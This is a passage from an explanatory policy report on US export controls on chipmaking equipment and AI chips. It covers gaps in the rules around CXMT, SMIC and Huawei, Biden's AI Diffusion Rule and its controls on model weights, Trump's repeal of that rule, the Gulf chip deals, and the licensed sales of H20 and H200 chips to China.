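They were most puzzled that BIS had left CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, off the Entity List, along with its HBM subsidiary. BIS had just barred Chinese companies from buying foreign HBM, and CXMT was the company best placed to replace it. Patel said that CXMT was China's largest buyer of chipmaking equipment and Applied Materials' biggest Chinese customer, and that the subsidiary was about a year from production. According to Patel, CXMT had earlier responded to the 18-nanometre limit by relabelling its 17-nanometre technology as 18.5.

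BIS did do something about the label. It replaced the half-pitch test with two physical ones, under which DRAM counts as advanced if each memory cell is smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if the chip or stack holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. A conventional DRAM cell takes up six squares whose sides equal the half-pitch. At 18 nanometres that gives

6 × 18 × 18 = 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 square micrometres

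The new limit is nearly the same as the old one for an ordinary cell, but an inspector can measure it. A true 17-nanometre cell would have an area of about 0.0017 square micrometres and fall under the control whatever its maker called it. The second test also covers HBM, which gains capacity by stacking layers without needing smaller cells.

The end-use control did limit what CXMT could buy, because it covers any Chinese plant that makes advanced DRAM, whether or not the plant's owner is on the Entity List. But the Japanese and Dutch rules have no full equivalent, and a seller breaks the US control only if it knows, or has reason to know, what the plant makes. Putting CXMT on the Entity List would have removed that doubt for American sellers. CXMT was still off the list when the House committee reported in October 2025, although it was on another US government list of companies linked to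 the Chinese military. Four of the five toolmakers counted it among their main customers in China, and all five sold to a sister company that was not on any list.

BIS also left out many of the plants that make chips for Huawei, more than half of them by Patel's count. Officials had told the Financial Times that the controls focused on advanced production, and people familiar with the debate said that some of the plants were not yet operating, so nobody could be sure what they would make. Patel objected that a factory buys its machines well before it makes chips. Most of TSMC's purchases for 2025, for instance, were for a 2-nanometre process whose chips would not appear until 2026. If BIS waits for a plant's first advanced chip before listing it, the plant will already have most of the equipment it needs.

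Allen compared the choice to the treatment of a suspected spy. A court presumes the suspect innocent, but an employer can withdraw a security clearance on suspicion alone, because the secrets are gone by the time there is proof. He thought BIS was behaving like the court. That approach seems right to methodical critics of the rule and to some of its defenders, because the alternative would sometimes lead BIS to cut off a plant that only ever meant to make chips for cars.

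SMIC's newer plants raise a similar problem. SMIC had linked an advanced plant to an older-generation one with a "wafer bridge", an overhead track that carried wafers between them, so the two worked as a single factory while the rules treated them as separate. The December rule told sellers to treat physically connected buildings as one facility unless they could show otherwise. Patel pointed out that this does not cover the plants SMIC has built since 2022 in Beijing, Tianjin and Shanghai, which SMIC says are for 28 nanometres and above. SMIC could still move wafers between unconnected buildings by truck, though less conveniently.

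The criticism about components is weaker. Patel worried that American companies such as Ultra Clean and MKS Instruments could still sell subsystems to Chinese toolmakers that were not on the Entity List. But BIS had broadened an end-use control in the same rule, and that control requires a licence for any item on the Commerce Control List that a Chinese-owned company will use to develop or produce most kinds of chipmaking equipment. It does not cover parts too ordinary to appear on that list, or foreign parts outside US jurisdiction. The House committee later asked BIS to work out, with the industry's help, which of these parts matter.

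Finally, BIS gave companies a month, until 31 December, to comply with the HBM control. Schneider predicted that planes full of memory would fly to China over the holidays. Patel was more forgiving, because Samsung had stocks of an older type of HBM that Nvidia no longer wanted and that Samsung could not easily sell elsewhere. But Samsung's interest in selling its stock was not a good reason for the US to allow the delay, particularly given the risk of stockpiling. Still, the extra month probably mattered less than the two years in which Chinese companies could buy HBM freely.

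### What China bought

The House committee collected sales data from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron, the five largest toolmakers, which together have 80 to 85% of the world market. Chinese customers paid them $38 billion in the 2024 financial year, 66% more than in 2022. China's share of their revenue reached 39%, and the committee's growth figures imply that it was about 25% two years earlier.

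Sales to China responded to each rule in much the same way. Patel recalled that toolmakers panicked in October 2022, until they and their customers saw how much the rule still allowed. China's share of the major toolmakers' sales then rose from around 30% to the high 40s, peaking at 49% for some. After the October 2023 update, sales dipped briefly, then recovered.

The table shows China's share of the lithography machines ASML sold, by number of units. The figures come from the House Select Committee on the CCP.

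| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry (older and less precise) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

Counting machines sold overstates China's importance to ASML, because none of the company's most expensive machines, the extreme ultraviolet ones, go to China. China accounted for 36% of 2024 revenue at both ASML and Applied Materials, 41% at KLA, 42% at Lam and 44% at Tokyo Electron, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025).

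China's share of ASML's revenue fell to 24% in early 2025, after the December rule, but the rule may not be the main reason. ASML's chief executive had forecast in 2024 that China would make up a little over 25% of system sales the next year. Allen expected a fall whatever BIS did, because Chinese companies had already bought three to five years' worth of equipment. ASML had told investors that some customers could not install machines as fast as they bought them.

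Much of the $38 billion paid for equipment to make older chips, which BIS had deliberately left unrestricted, so the total is not a measure of how badly the controls failed. The committee itself found that China's capacity for advanced logic chips had grown little since 2020, and Allen said that a shortage of equipment kept SMIC from making as many 7-nanometre chips as it wanted. The sales of machines that work for both old and new chips are more worrying, because a plant with enough of them can switch from old chips to new ones.

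### Would countrywide controls work better?

The committee concluded that the US and its allies should restrict sales of far more equipment to all of China and rely less on lists of companies. Its data support this. In 2024 state-owned companies accounted for 69% of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue, and a single agency of the Shenzhen city government owned several chip plants in Huawei's network as well as SiCarrier, a company trying to replace ASML. BIS listed one of the plants, PXW, in December 2022 but did not list two others, SwaySure and PST, until December 2024.

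Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already on US restricted lists fell by about $900 million. But its sales to all companies on those lists by February 2025, including ones added after the sale, rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that the companies listed later had taken over the work of those listed earlier. It did not allege that Lam or any other toolmaker broke the law.

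Listing a company did not always stop sales to it either. Between 2021 and 2024, BIS approved 110 of one toolmaker's 196 applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates and denied 22, under a policy that Trump's first administration set in 2020 and Biden's inherited. It approved 39 of another toolmaker's 66 applications and denied five. Both companies' other applications were pending or returned without a decision. These licences were probably for older equipment, and so consistent with the policy, but they show that the Entity List was less strict than it sounds.

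The committee would extend countrywide control to every machine that can handle 300-millimetre wafers, the large silicon discs on which factories make nearly all chips at 90 nanometres and below. Chinese buyers would struggle to design around a rule based on wafer diameter. But factories also use these wafers to make chips for washing machines, cars and industrial equipment, so the restriction would reach far outside Sullivan's "small yard". BIS defended its narrower approach in December 2024, saying it wanted to affect advanced production without significantly disrupting commercial supply chains, but conceded that calibrated rules tend to be more complicated.

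The committee's other main proposal is narrower. BIS has already identified some dual-purpose tools, including the NXT:1980i, as useful for advanced chips, but it restricts them only for particular plants and companies. The proposal would extend that control across China. The case for this is much stronger, because the control would no longer depend on where a machine will be in five years.

Officials and toolmakers have given three main replies, about allies, revenue and substitutes. On allies, the sales data support both sides. American toolmakers' sales to companies that were already restricted fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million, while ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled theirs, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion. So a US rule that doesn't bind Dutch and Japanese companies shifts business to them, which is why Allen thought the controls had to be multilateral. This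 is more true of Tokyo Electron, which competes directly with American companies, than of ASML, which has no American rival in lithography. But the same figures also show how much equipment restricted companies can still buy under the existing arrangement.

Schneider argued that the US does not strictly need its allies' consent. It could remove the exemption for Japan and the Netherlands, and their companies could hardly redesign their machines to avoid the controls, since almost every machine contains a chip made with American tools. The committee would try diplomacy first and then remove the exemption. The legal argument looks sound to medium-term planners, but using it would mean coercing the two governments whose help the US most needs to find out what ASML and Tokyo Electron ship and service. Waiting for them also has considerable drawbacks, because negotiation among agencies, companies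 and allies had held BIS to about one major update a year, and Chinese buyers stocked up between updates.

Some of the best evidence against the toolmakers on revenue comes from their own executives. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China were shut out, customers would build the factories elsewhere after perhaps "a temporary hiccup". Rick Wallace of KLA said it didn't matter much to KLA where its customers invested. But they were talking about long-run demand, and losing China, when it provides 39% of revenue, would hurt for some years. Toolmakers also fear lasting damage, because Chinese competitors would grow in the market they had left.

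China already has such competitors, though they are small. Chinese toolmakers had 14% of their home market in 2023, up from 6% in 2020, and had not yet produced a commercially viable immersion lithography machine. The committee argues that partial controls help them most, since they can replace a few restricted machines at a time while foreign suppliers provide the rest of the production line. A broad ban would force them to replace everything at once, but it would also guarantee them every customer in China. Which effect would be larger depends more on Chinese industry than on the rules.

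China can also retaliate. After the December 2024 rule, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US and restricted graphite exports (Holland & Knight, 2024).

China has been stockpiling for several years, so the committee's prediction that its advanced production "would grind to a halt" under a countrywide ban seems too strong. Restricting maintenance could have a quicker effect, because machines already in China still need parts and engineers. American companies have needed a licence to service advanced Chinese plants since 2022. ASML, a Dutch company, runs a repair centre in Beijing.

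### Chips that foundries abroad made for Huawei

A Chinese company doesn't need chipmaking equipment if a foreign foundry makes its chips. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, but in October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC die. The orders had apparently come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not then on the Entity List. Allen later put the number of dies at more than two million. This was a larger failure than any single gap in the equipment rules because it gave Huawei finished dies from the world's best foundry.

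BIS responded in January 2025, days before Biden left office, with the foundry due diligence rule. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip it makes at 16/14 nanometres or below is a restricted data-centre chip. There were three main ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is one that BIS has approved or authorised.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and Macau, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
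- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same thing.

Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a typical phone processor has fewer than 30 billion, so the limit separates the two fairly well. The rule's main advantage is that a foundry no longer has to trust what a designer says a chip is for. The foundry or packager can check the chip's size even if a shell company lies about its customers.

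Trump's BIS kept the rule and narrowed the ways around it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster explains that the options for a designer that BIS has not approved or authorised now depend on where the designer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. BIS wanted more oversight of companies that use advanced production in third countries. According to a South Korean trade press report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), the aim was to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies abroad. 이 adds that the change also affects Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging firms, which had used the approved-packager route to handle such orders quickly.

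### Equipment in Trump's second term

The second Trump administration has done less about equipment than about chips. Its clearest change on equipment was to the rules for foreign-owned plants in China. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory there, and TSMC makes older logic chips in Nanjing. Under Biden, all three could bring in American equipment without applying for each shipment. In August and September 2025, BIS revoked those permissions, effective at the end of the year. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not to expand or upgrade them. It then gave the companies annual licences for 2026, which kept the plants working but let the US reconsider every year.

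The Affiliates Rule, now suspended, would also have restricted plants owned by listed chipmakers. It would not have covered CXMT, which was not listed, and would have done little about Huawei's network in Shenzhen, where the plants share an unlisted parent and do not own one another.

The administration otherwise left Biden's equipment rules largely in place, including the exemption for Japan and the Netherlands, which still applied when the committee reported. The main parts of the November 2026 rule do not address chipmaking equipment, and members of Congress have taken up the countrywide approach in a bill called the MATCH Act. The HBM control still covers only separate stacks, so a Chinese company with a licence to import Nvidia's H200 gets a newer generation of memory attached to the processor than the one it is barred from buying separately.

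## Why did Biden set worldwide limits on AI chips and models, and why did Trump repeal them?

Controls on equipment limit what Chinese factories can make, but they don't affect Nvidia chips that a buyer in another country imports legally and then resells or rents to a Chinese company. In October 2023, BIS had therefore extended its licence requirement to several dozen other countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which wanted to build large AI data centres and had close ties with China.

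The licences gave American officials something to bargain with. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, got access to Nvidia chips after it agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) reports that Microsoft and the administration saw this as an important achievement, but that the talks took months and frustrated most of the people involved. Officials could not negotiate this way with every country that wanted a data centre, so they wrote standard terms. BIS released them as the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office.

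### Who could buy how many chips

The rule required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips, those in category 3A090.a, anywhere in the world. BIS relaxed the requirement for some buyers, depending on where they were located and where their ultimate parent company was headquartered.

Eighteen allies got almost unrestricted access to AI chips. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule's text, lists them as Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company from one of these allies could buy any number of chips for use within the group once it certified that it would not pass them on to companies from elsewhere without permission.

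For China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and for their companies abroad, BIS kept the presumption of denial.

Most of the world fell in between, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Poland. BIS would presume approval for a country in this middle group until the chips it had licensed there since the start of 2025 reached a total of 790 million TPP. It would then deny further applications until after 2027. Using the H100's TPP of about 15,824, the cap comes to

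790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

A government could double its country's cap by agreeing to align its export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the US.

Because BIS set the cap in computing power, a country could have bought fewer chips as they got faster. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* converts the cap to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,200 of its later GB300s. The country would still get the same amount of computing power, but a shrinking share of the world's total. Sullivan's fixed ceiling for China had worked in a similar way, and BIS was now applying a version of it to friendly countries.

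Two kinds of purchase did not count towards the national cap, which made it looser than it sounds. One was small orders, since a buyer could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were below this limit, many of them from universities and medical institutions.

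Trusted data-centre operators could get far more chips. A company from the middle group could apply for "national" status, which gave it a separate limit for each country where it operated. A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for "universal" status, which let it build in most of the world but limited the share of its computing power that it could place abroad.

| Buyer | Limit | H100 equivalents |
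|---|---|---|
| Company from an allied country, buying for use within the allied group | None | No limit |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 |
| Other licensed buyers, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million TPP | 50,000 |
| The same, with a government agreement | 1.58 billion TPP | 100,000 |
| National operator, per country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion TPP | 100,000 |
| National operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion TPP | 320,000 |
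| Universal operator | 25% of its total outside the US and the allies, 7% in any one such country | Depends on the operator |

American companies with universal status also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. For example, an American cloud company with a million H100s could place up to 500,000 of them abroad. At most 250,000 of those could be outside the allied group, and at most 70,000 could be in any one country outside it, such as Malaysia.

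In return, operators had to report their chips to BIS twice a year, remove Chinese AI chips from their supply chains, and have an outside assessor certify their cybersecurity every year. Their server rooms could not have windows. National operators also had to show how they would verify that chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals between the chips and nearby secure servers.

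The geographic limits would have changed little at first for most large companies. CSIS cites SemiAnalysis data showing that over 50% of AI data-centre capacity was already in the US, and over 75% was in the US or the allied group. Oracle was an exception, because its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have taken it over the 7% limit.

### The control on model weights

Limits on chips are much less useful if someone can steal the finished model. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and months of work, but the result is a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without repeating the training.

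BIS therefore created a new entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its advertised peak, which is a realistic rate for training, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, 50,000 of them would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 50,000) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

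A buyer with 1,700 H100s would need more than four and a half years to reach the threshold, so the exemption for small orders is consistent with it. The national cap is less so. CSIS says the rule aimed to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier, but a country that put its whole allocation in one cluster could have reached the threshold in two months.

BIS dealt with this by restricting training as well as chips. Trusted operators could not train a covered model outside the US and the 18 allies, or rent computing power to a company from outside those countries to train one. They could still run models for customers in the middle group, and fine-tune a covered model there if this took no more than 25% of the operations used in the original training.

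Sending covered weights abroad required a licence, with a presumption of denial for companies from outside the allied group. Companies from within the group could store weights in most countries if the data centre met security standards. Under one standard, if an interface could leak the whole model within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, thoroughly reviewed set of functions. Leaking a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, in six months would take a transfer speed of about 63 kilobytes per second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

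One objection was that the control covered too little. According to Winter-Levy, no existing model met the threshold when BIS published the rule. Anyone could also publish weights openly without restriction. The threshold would rise as open models improved, because BIS exempted any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open one. The exemption was sensible, since there is little point in guarding a model weaker than one anybody can download. But it meant that strong open models, including Chinese ones, could eventually lead to every closed model being exempt.

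The exemption for published weights might also have encouraged developers to publish. If a developer in a middle-group country had trained a powerful model on American chips, the weights would have come under US control unless it published them. CSIS argues that this gave those countries a reason to favour open models, a field in which China was already the most prolific contributor.

Export limits on model weights were also hard to enforce, because customs officers cannot inspect files sent over the internet. Cremean (2026), in a law review article, argues that AI export controls must be narrow and that regulators must consider whether they would limit the spread of AI software abroad. By that test, the licence requirement for weights looks weak against a determined thief. The security standards look better, because they applied to known data centres that outside assessors could check. They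 were probably the most useful part of the policy on models, but BIS abandoned the rule before the January 2026 deadline for meeting them.

### What the US has done about models since

Trump's BIS announced no substitute for the weights control when it dropped the rule in May 2025. In November 2026 it removed the control's entry, 4E091, as Morrison Foerster notes. None of the main changes in the November rule concerns weights. The rule restricts the computing power that Chinese companies can use, which affects the models they can train but doesn't stop them from copying existing ones.

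Attention has meanwhile moved to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A company can ask a leading model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. The copy is usually weaker than the original but costs much less to make. Chhabra (2025), a former Biden official who now works for Anthropic, told the Senate that Chinese labs of all sizes use distillation to stay close behind American ones and make up for their lack of computing power. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the issue because it sells access to models that competitors could distil. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

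The Diffusion Rule would not have stopped distillation, because distillation doesn't require a model's weights and the rule deliberately let customers abroad use models over the internet. Distillation is also hard to detect, because each question can look like ordinary use and the pattern is visible only across many accounts. The government has so far relied largely on developers to deal with it. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and said the government would share information with AI companies and help them coordinate their defences. This approach seems to suit the problem better than a licence requirement, though it depends on companies being willing to turn away paying customers.

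### Would the caps have pushed countries towards China?

Nvidia attacked the rule on the day it came out. Its vice president of government affairs called it "sweeping overreach" and a "regulatory morass", according to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last-minute export controls* (2025). Oracle's criticism was harsher. Both companies stood to lose sales or planned data centres, but their strategic argument deserves an answer. They said that countries that could not get enough American chips would buy Chinese ones.

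Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025) makes the argument more carefully. It describes customers in the middle group who worried about being able to buy enough computing power in future, and warns of a repeat of 5G, the mobile network technology in which Chinese suppliers rose quickly a decade ago. Microsoft wanted the government to scrap the caps and the middle group but keep the security standards. Those standards would also have suited Microsoft because a large cloud company, unlike a new competitor, already does much of what they require.

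In *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, adds that chip companies need large markets to pay for the next generation of products. ITIF reasons that if the US wants its firms to depend less on Chinese customers, it should help them sell to the rest of the world, but the rule capped how much they could sell to 120 countries.

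Biden's officials had considered the risk of Chinese competition and thought it was small for the time being. According to Winter-Levy, they saw no evidence that China could export large numbers of AI chips. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced AI chips, and Chinese companies were still stockpiling and smuggling foreign chips for use at home. CSIS also thought Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term.

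This is a good answer for 2025 but a weaker one for 2030. A government choosing a cloud supplier wants to know whether it can expand in five years, and BIS had promised only to review the caps each year after 2027. In the near term, Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so chips withheld under a cap would mostly have gone to another buyer. ITIF's worry about lost revenue applies more to a future when chips are plentiful.

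The diplomatic damage was more immediate. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in the middle group, including Poland and the Baltic states, which had strongly supported US policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Microsoft had just announced a $700 million data-centre expansion in Poland, whose leaders wanted to know why the US had put them in that group. CSIS suggests that American officials reserved the top group for countries whose export enforcement resembled their own, though that explanation was unlikely to satisfy Poland. It also doubts that the middle group had to choose between the US and China. Some of these countries might have worked together on less advanced technology and moved out of US control over many years.

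Malaysia still shows why officials worried about diversion. CSIS expected the rule to hit Malaysia hardest because its data-centre capacity was set to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027. But ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of that capacity. Exempting Malaysia would have left Chinese companies one of their largest openings.

In Nover's *Did Biden's chip rules go too far?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, speaking generally, says that looser controls on other countries would probably undermine efforts to stop smuggling to China. He also notes that all of Biden's chip controls were based on the assumption that developers would keep needing more computing power and that better algorithms could not substitute for it.

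The rule's second purpose was to keep the largest AI clusters in the US and allied countries. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) compares AI data centres with chip factories, solar panels and batteries, which the US pioneered and then lost to other countries. Subsidies and cheap power can draw data centres abroad in the same way, and a foreign government could then seize the chips or decide who may use them. This purpose is easier to defend than the national caps, because limits on each operator's share of computing abroad could have achieved much of it without ranking US allies.

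Anthropic asked BIS to tighten the rule by lowering the 1,700-chip exemption, which it valued at about $40 million of hardware, because smugglers could make repeated purchases just below the limit. The rule counted all orders by one parent company together, so a smuggler would have needed several companies. But shell companies are cheap to set up, and 30 of them could have bought 51,000 H100s a year in a country whose official cap for three years was 50,000. BIS would have received paperwork for these orders, but catching the smugglers would have depended largely on whether it had the staff to read it. Anthropic also asked for more enforcement funding. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) endorsed the rule's security aims but urged the government to match any revision to what it could enforce.

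### How Trump dropped the rule

The Biden administration had given companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, which left Trump to decide whether to keep it. Two days before the deadline, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS gave reasons similar to the companies' objections. It said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS promised to replace the rule.

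It also issued guidance that day on smuggling and on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that, according to Commerce, using Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, but the announcement on BIS's website only warns of the risks. The guidance is relevant to the argument about Chinese competition because a foreign data centre that fears US penalties is less likely to choose Huawei.

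Trump's officials could drop the rule with a press release because BIS had made it without Congress. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* criticises both administrations for making policy this way, which leaves chip companies without predictable rules to plan around.

BIS took eighteen months to replace the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that during that time, companies could not be sure whether parts of the rule that repeated earlier BIS guidance still applied. BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that restricted remote access and added licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia.

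BIS kept two parts of Biden's rule. One is a licence exception that lets private companies receive advanced chips to develop, manufacture or store them, if the final customer is outside China and the other embargoed countries. The other extends the foreign direct product rule for AI chips to every destination, including those where a sale doesn't need a licence. The Trump administration rejected Biden's worldwide caps but kept the legal reach that a future administration would need to impose new ones.

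### The Gulf deals

Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day BIS said it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia said there that it would supply several hundred thousand chips over five years to Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, starting with 18,000 GB300s. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, the US and the UAE announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus that G42 would build and American companies would help operate. A preliminary agreement reportedly allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies.

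The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to those of the US, to prevent diversion of chips, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as the ones at home. Biden's rule had no condition like the last one. The financing condition can be read as a response to the fear of losing data centres to other countries, but it also means that the number of chips the UAE could have depended partly on its ability to pay.

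The plans were much larger than the first exports. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each. CSIS's conversion implies that a GB300 counts as about 3.8 H100s, so each company could get the equivalent of

35,000 × 3.8 ≈ 133,000 H100s

Under the Diffusion Rule, a national operator could have held 100,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 and about 170,000 by the middle of 2026. Trump's first approvals for G42 and Humain were therefore only somewhat faster than Biden's schedule.

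If all 500,000 chips a year in the full plan for the UAE were GB300s, however, G42's share would be about 380,000 H100 equivalents annually, more than Biden's limit of 320,000 in total by 2027. The American companies' share would be about 1.5 million a year. To place that many in one country under the 7% limit, they would have needed more than 21 million worldwide between them. The repeal's main effect on the Gulf was to make a plan of this size possible.

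The security terms are harder to compare. Biden's rule set them out publicly in detail, including requirements for windows and guard patrols, and they were broadly the same for every operator. Commerce said that G42 and Humain had to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements but did not publish them in similar detail. Separate deals let the US demand more from a riskier buyer, as Biden's officials had done with G42. But outsiders cannot easily check whether it has done so, and the deals bring back the slow negotiations that the Diffusion Rule was supposed to replace. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, warned in May 2025 that chip deals with the Gulf gave China an opening unless the US first wrote a new chip rule.

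### Promoting exports

For the rest of the world, the Trump administration has put more effort into selling American AI than into restricting it. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order that led to the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department launched that October (Baker Botts, *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*). The programme invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers "full-stack" packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications. Commerce wants to assemble a "menu of priority AI export packages" for allies and partners (quoted in CyberScoop, *Commerce setting up new AI export regime*).

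According to the Federal Register notice (2026), companies could apply from 1 April to 30 June 2026, and Commerce intended to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal. Mondaq's *US Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* lists faster export licence reviews and priority access to federal credit among the benefits. PolicyRisk adds that each group needs a lead member based in the United States and selection does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a contract.

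The programme is a response to the fear that countries will turn to Chinese suppliers. A country that buys a whole package will probably find it harder to switch later than one that buys only chips. But the programme isn't a substitute for export controls, because it rewards companies that apply and sets no conditions on those that sell abroad without its help.

Some critics thought the repeal was reasonable but wanted firmer conditions in the promised replacement. In a July 2025 letter to the Secretaries of Commerce and State, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, accepted that the Diffusion Rule was "overly complicated and burdensome" (Warren and Rounds, 2025). They asked the administration to preserve the incentives for companies to keep most of their computing power for training frontier models in the United States, and to impose strong security requirements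 on data centres abroad.

The November 2026 rule partly meets the second request, since it makes foreign data centres investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers. Unlike Biden's rule, it does not require American operators to keep half of their computing power in the United States.

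## Why did Trump allow some AI chips to be sold to China?

While Trump's officials were approving chips for the Gulf, they first tightened and then loosened controls on China. In April 2025 they restricted the H20, which Biden had allowed China to buy. By January 2026 they were accepting licence applications for the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP.

### The H20 and the 15% charge

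On 9 April 2025, BIS told Nvidia by letter, without publishing a rule, that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had designed the chip to fall just below the 2023 limits. The company said in a filing with the US securities regulator that the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a use BIS had restricted since 2022. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer sell.

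On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences after all, and AMD soon received the same assurance for its MI308. In *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, Becher calls this a quiet reversal. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the decision on television the next day, saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the US wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

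In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, told The Wire China that the US had given China "a bridge" between its current shortage of advanced chips and its long-term goal of making its own.

Few Chinese companies bought Nvidia's H20 chip after Trump allowed its sale. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, so the US government's 15% share of the revenue would have been at most $7.5 million.

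### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025, about six weeks after meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X, to China in exchange for a 25% payment to the US government, according to JD Supra. BIS turned the announcement into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026.

The rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. The H200 is well inside both limits. The TPP limit is more than four times 4,800, the level at which Biden's rules presumed a license would be denied.

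To qualify for case-by-case review, the seller has to certify several things to BIS, including these:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders.
- Production for China will not take foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips for American users.
- The chips are not for a military user or use, or for anyone on the Entity List, and no such party will have remote access to them.
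- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the US will test every shipment there before export.

The laboratory can test a sample from each batch to check that the chips perform as the seller described. This would catch a more powerful chip sold under a false label, but it can't show what a buyer will do with a real H200.

There is also a volume cap. A seller's exports of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States since the chip first went on sale there. If Nvidia had supplied a million H200s to American customers since 2024, for example, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The cap also prevents a repeat of the A800 and H800, because a chip made only for China would have no American sales and therefore a cap of zero.

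The certification about foundry capacity is harder to take at face value. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips use a version of the same TSMC manufacturing process as the H200. When TSMC has no spare capacity, each wafer of H200s made for China displaces one that could have gone to an American customer. The condition also doesn't cover high-bandwidth memory, which has been at least as scarce as foundry capacity.

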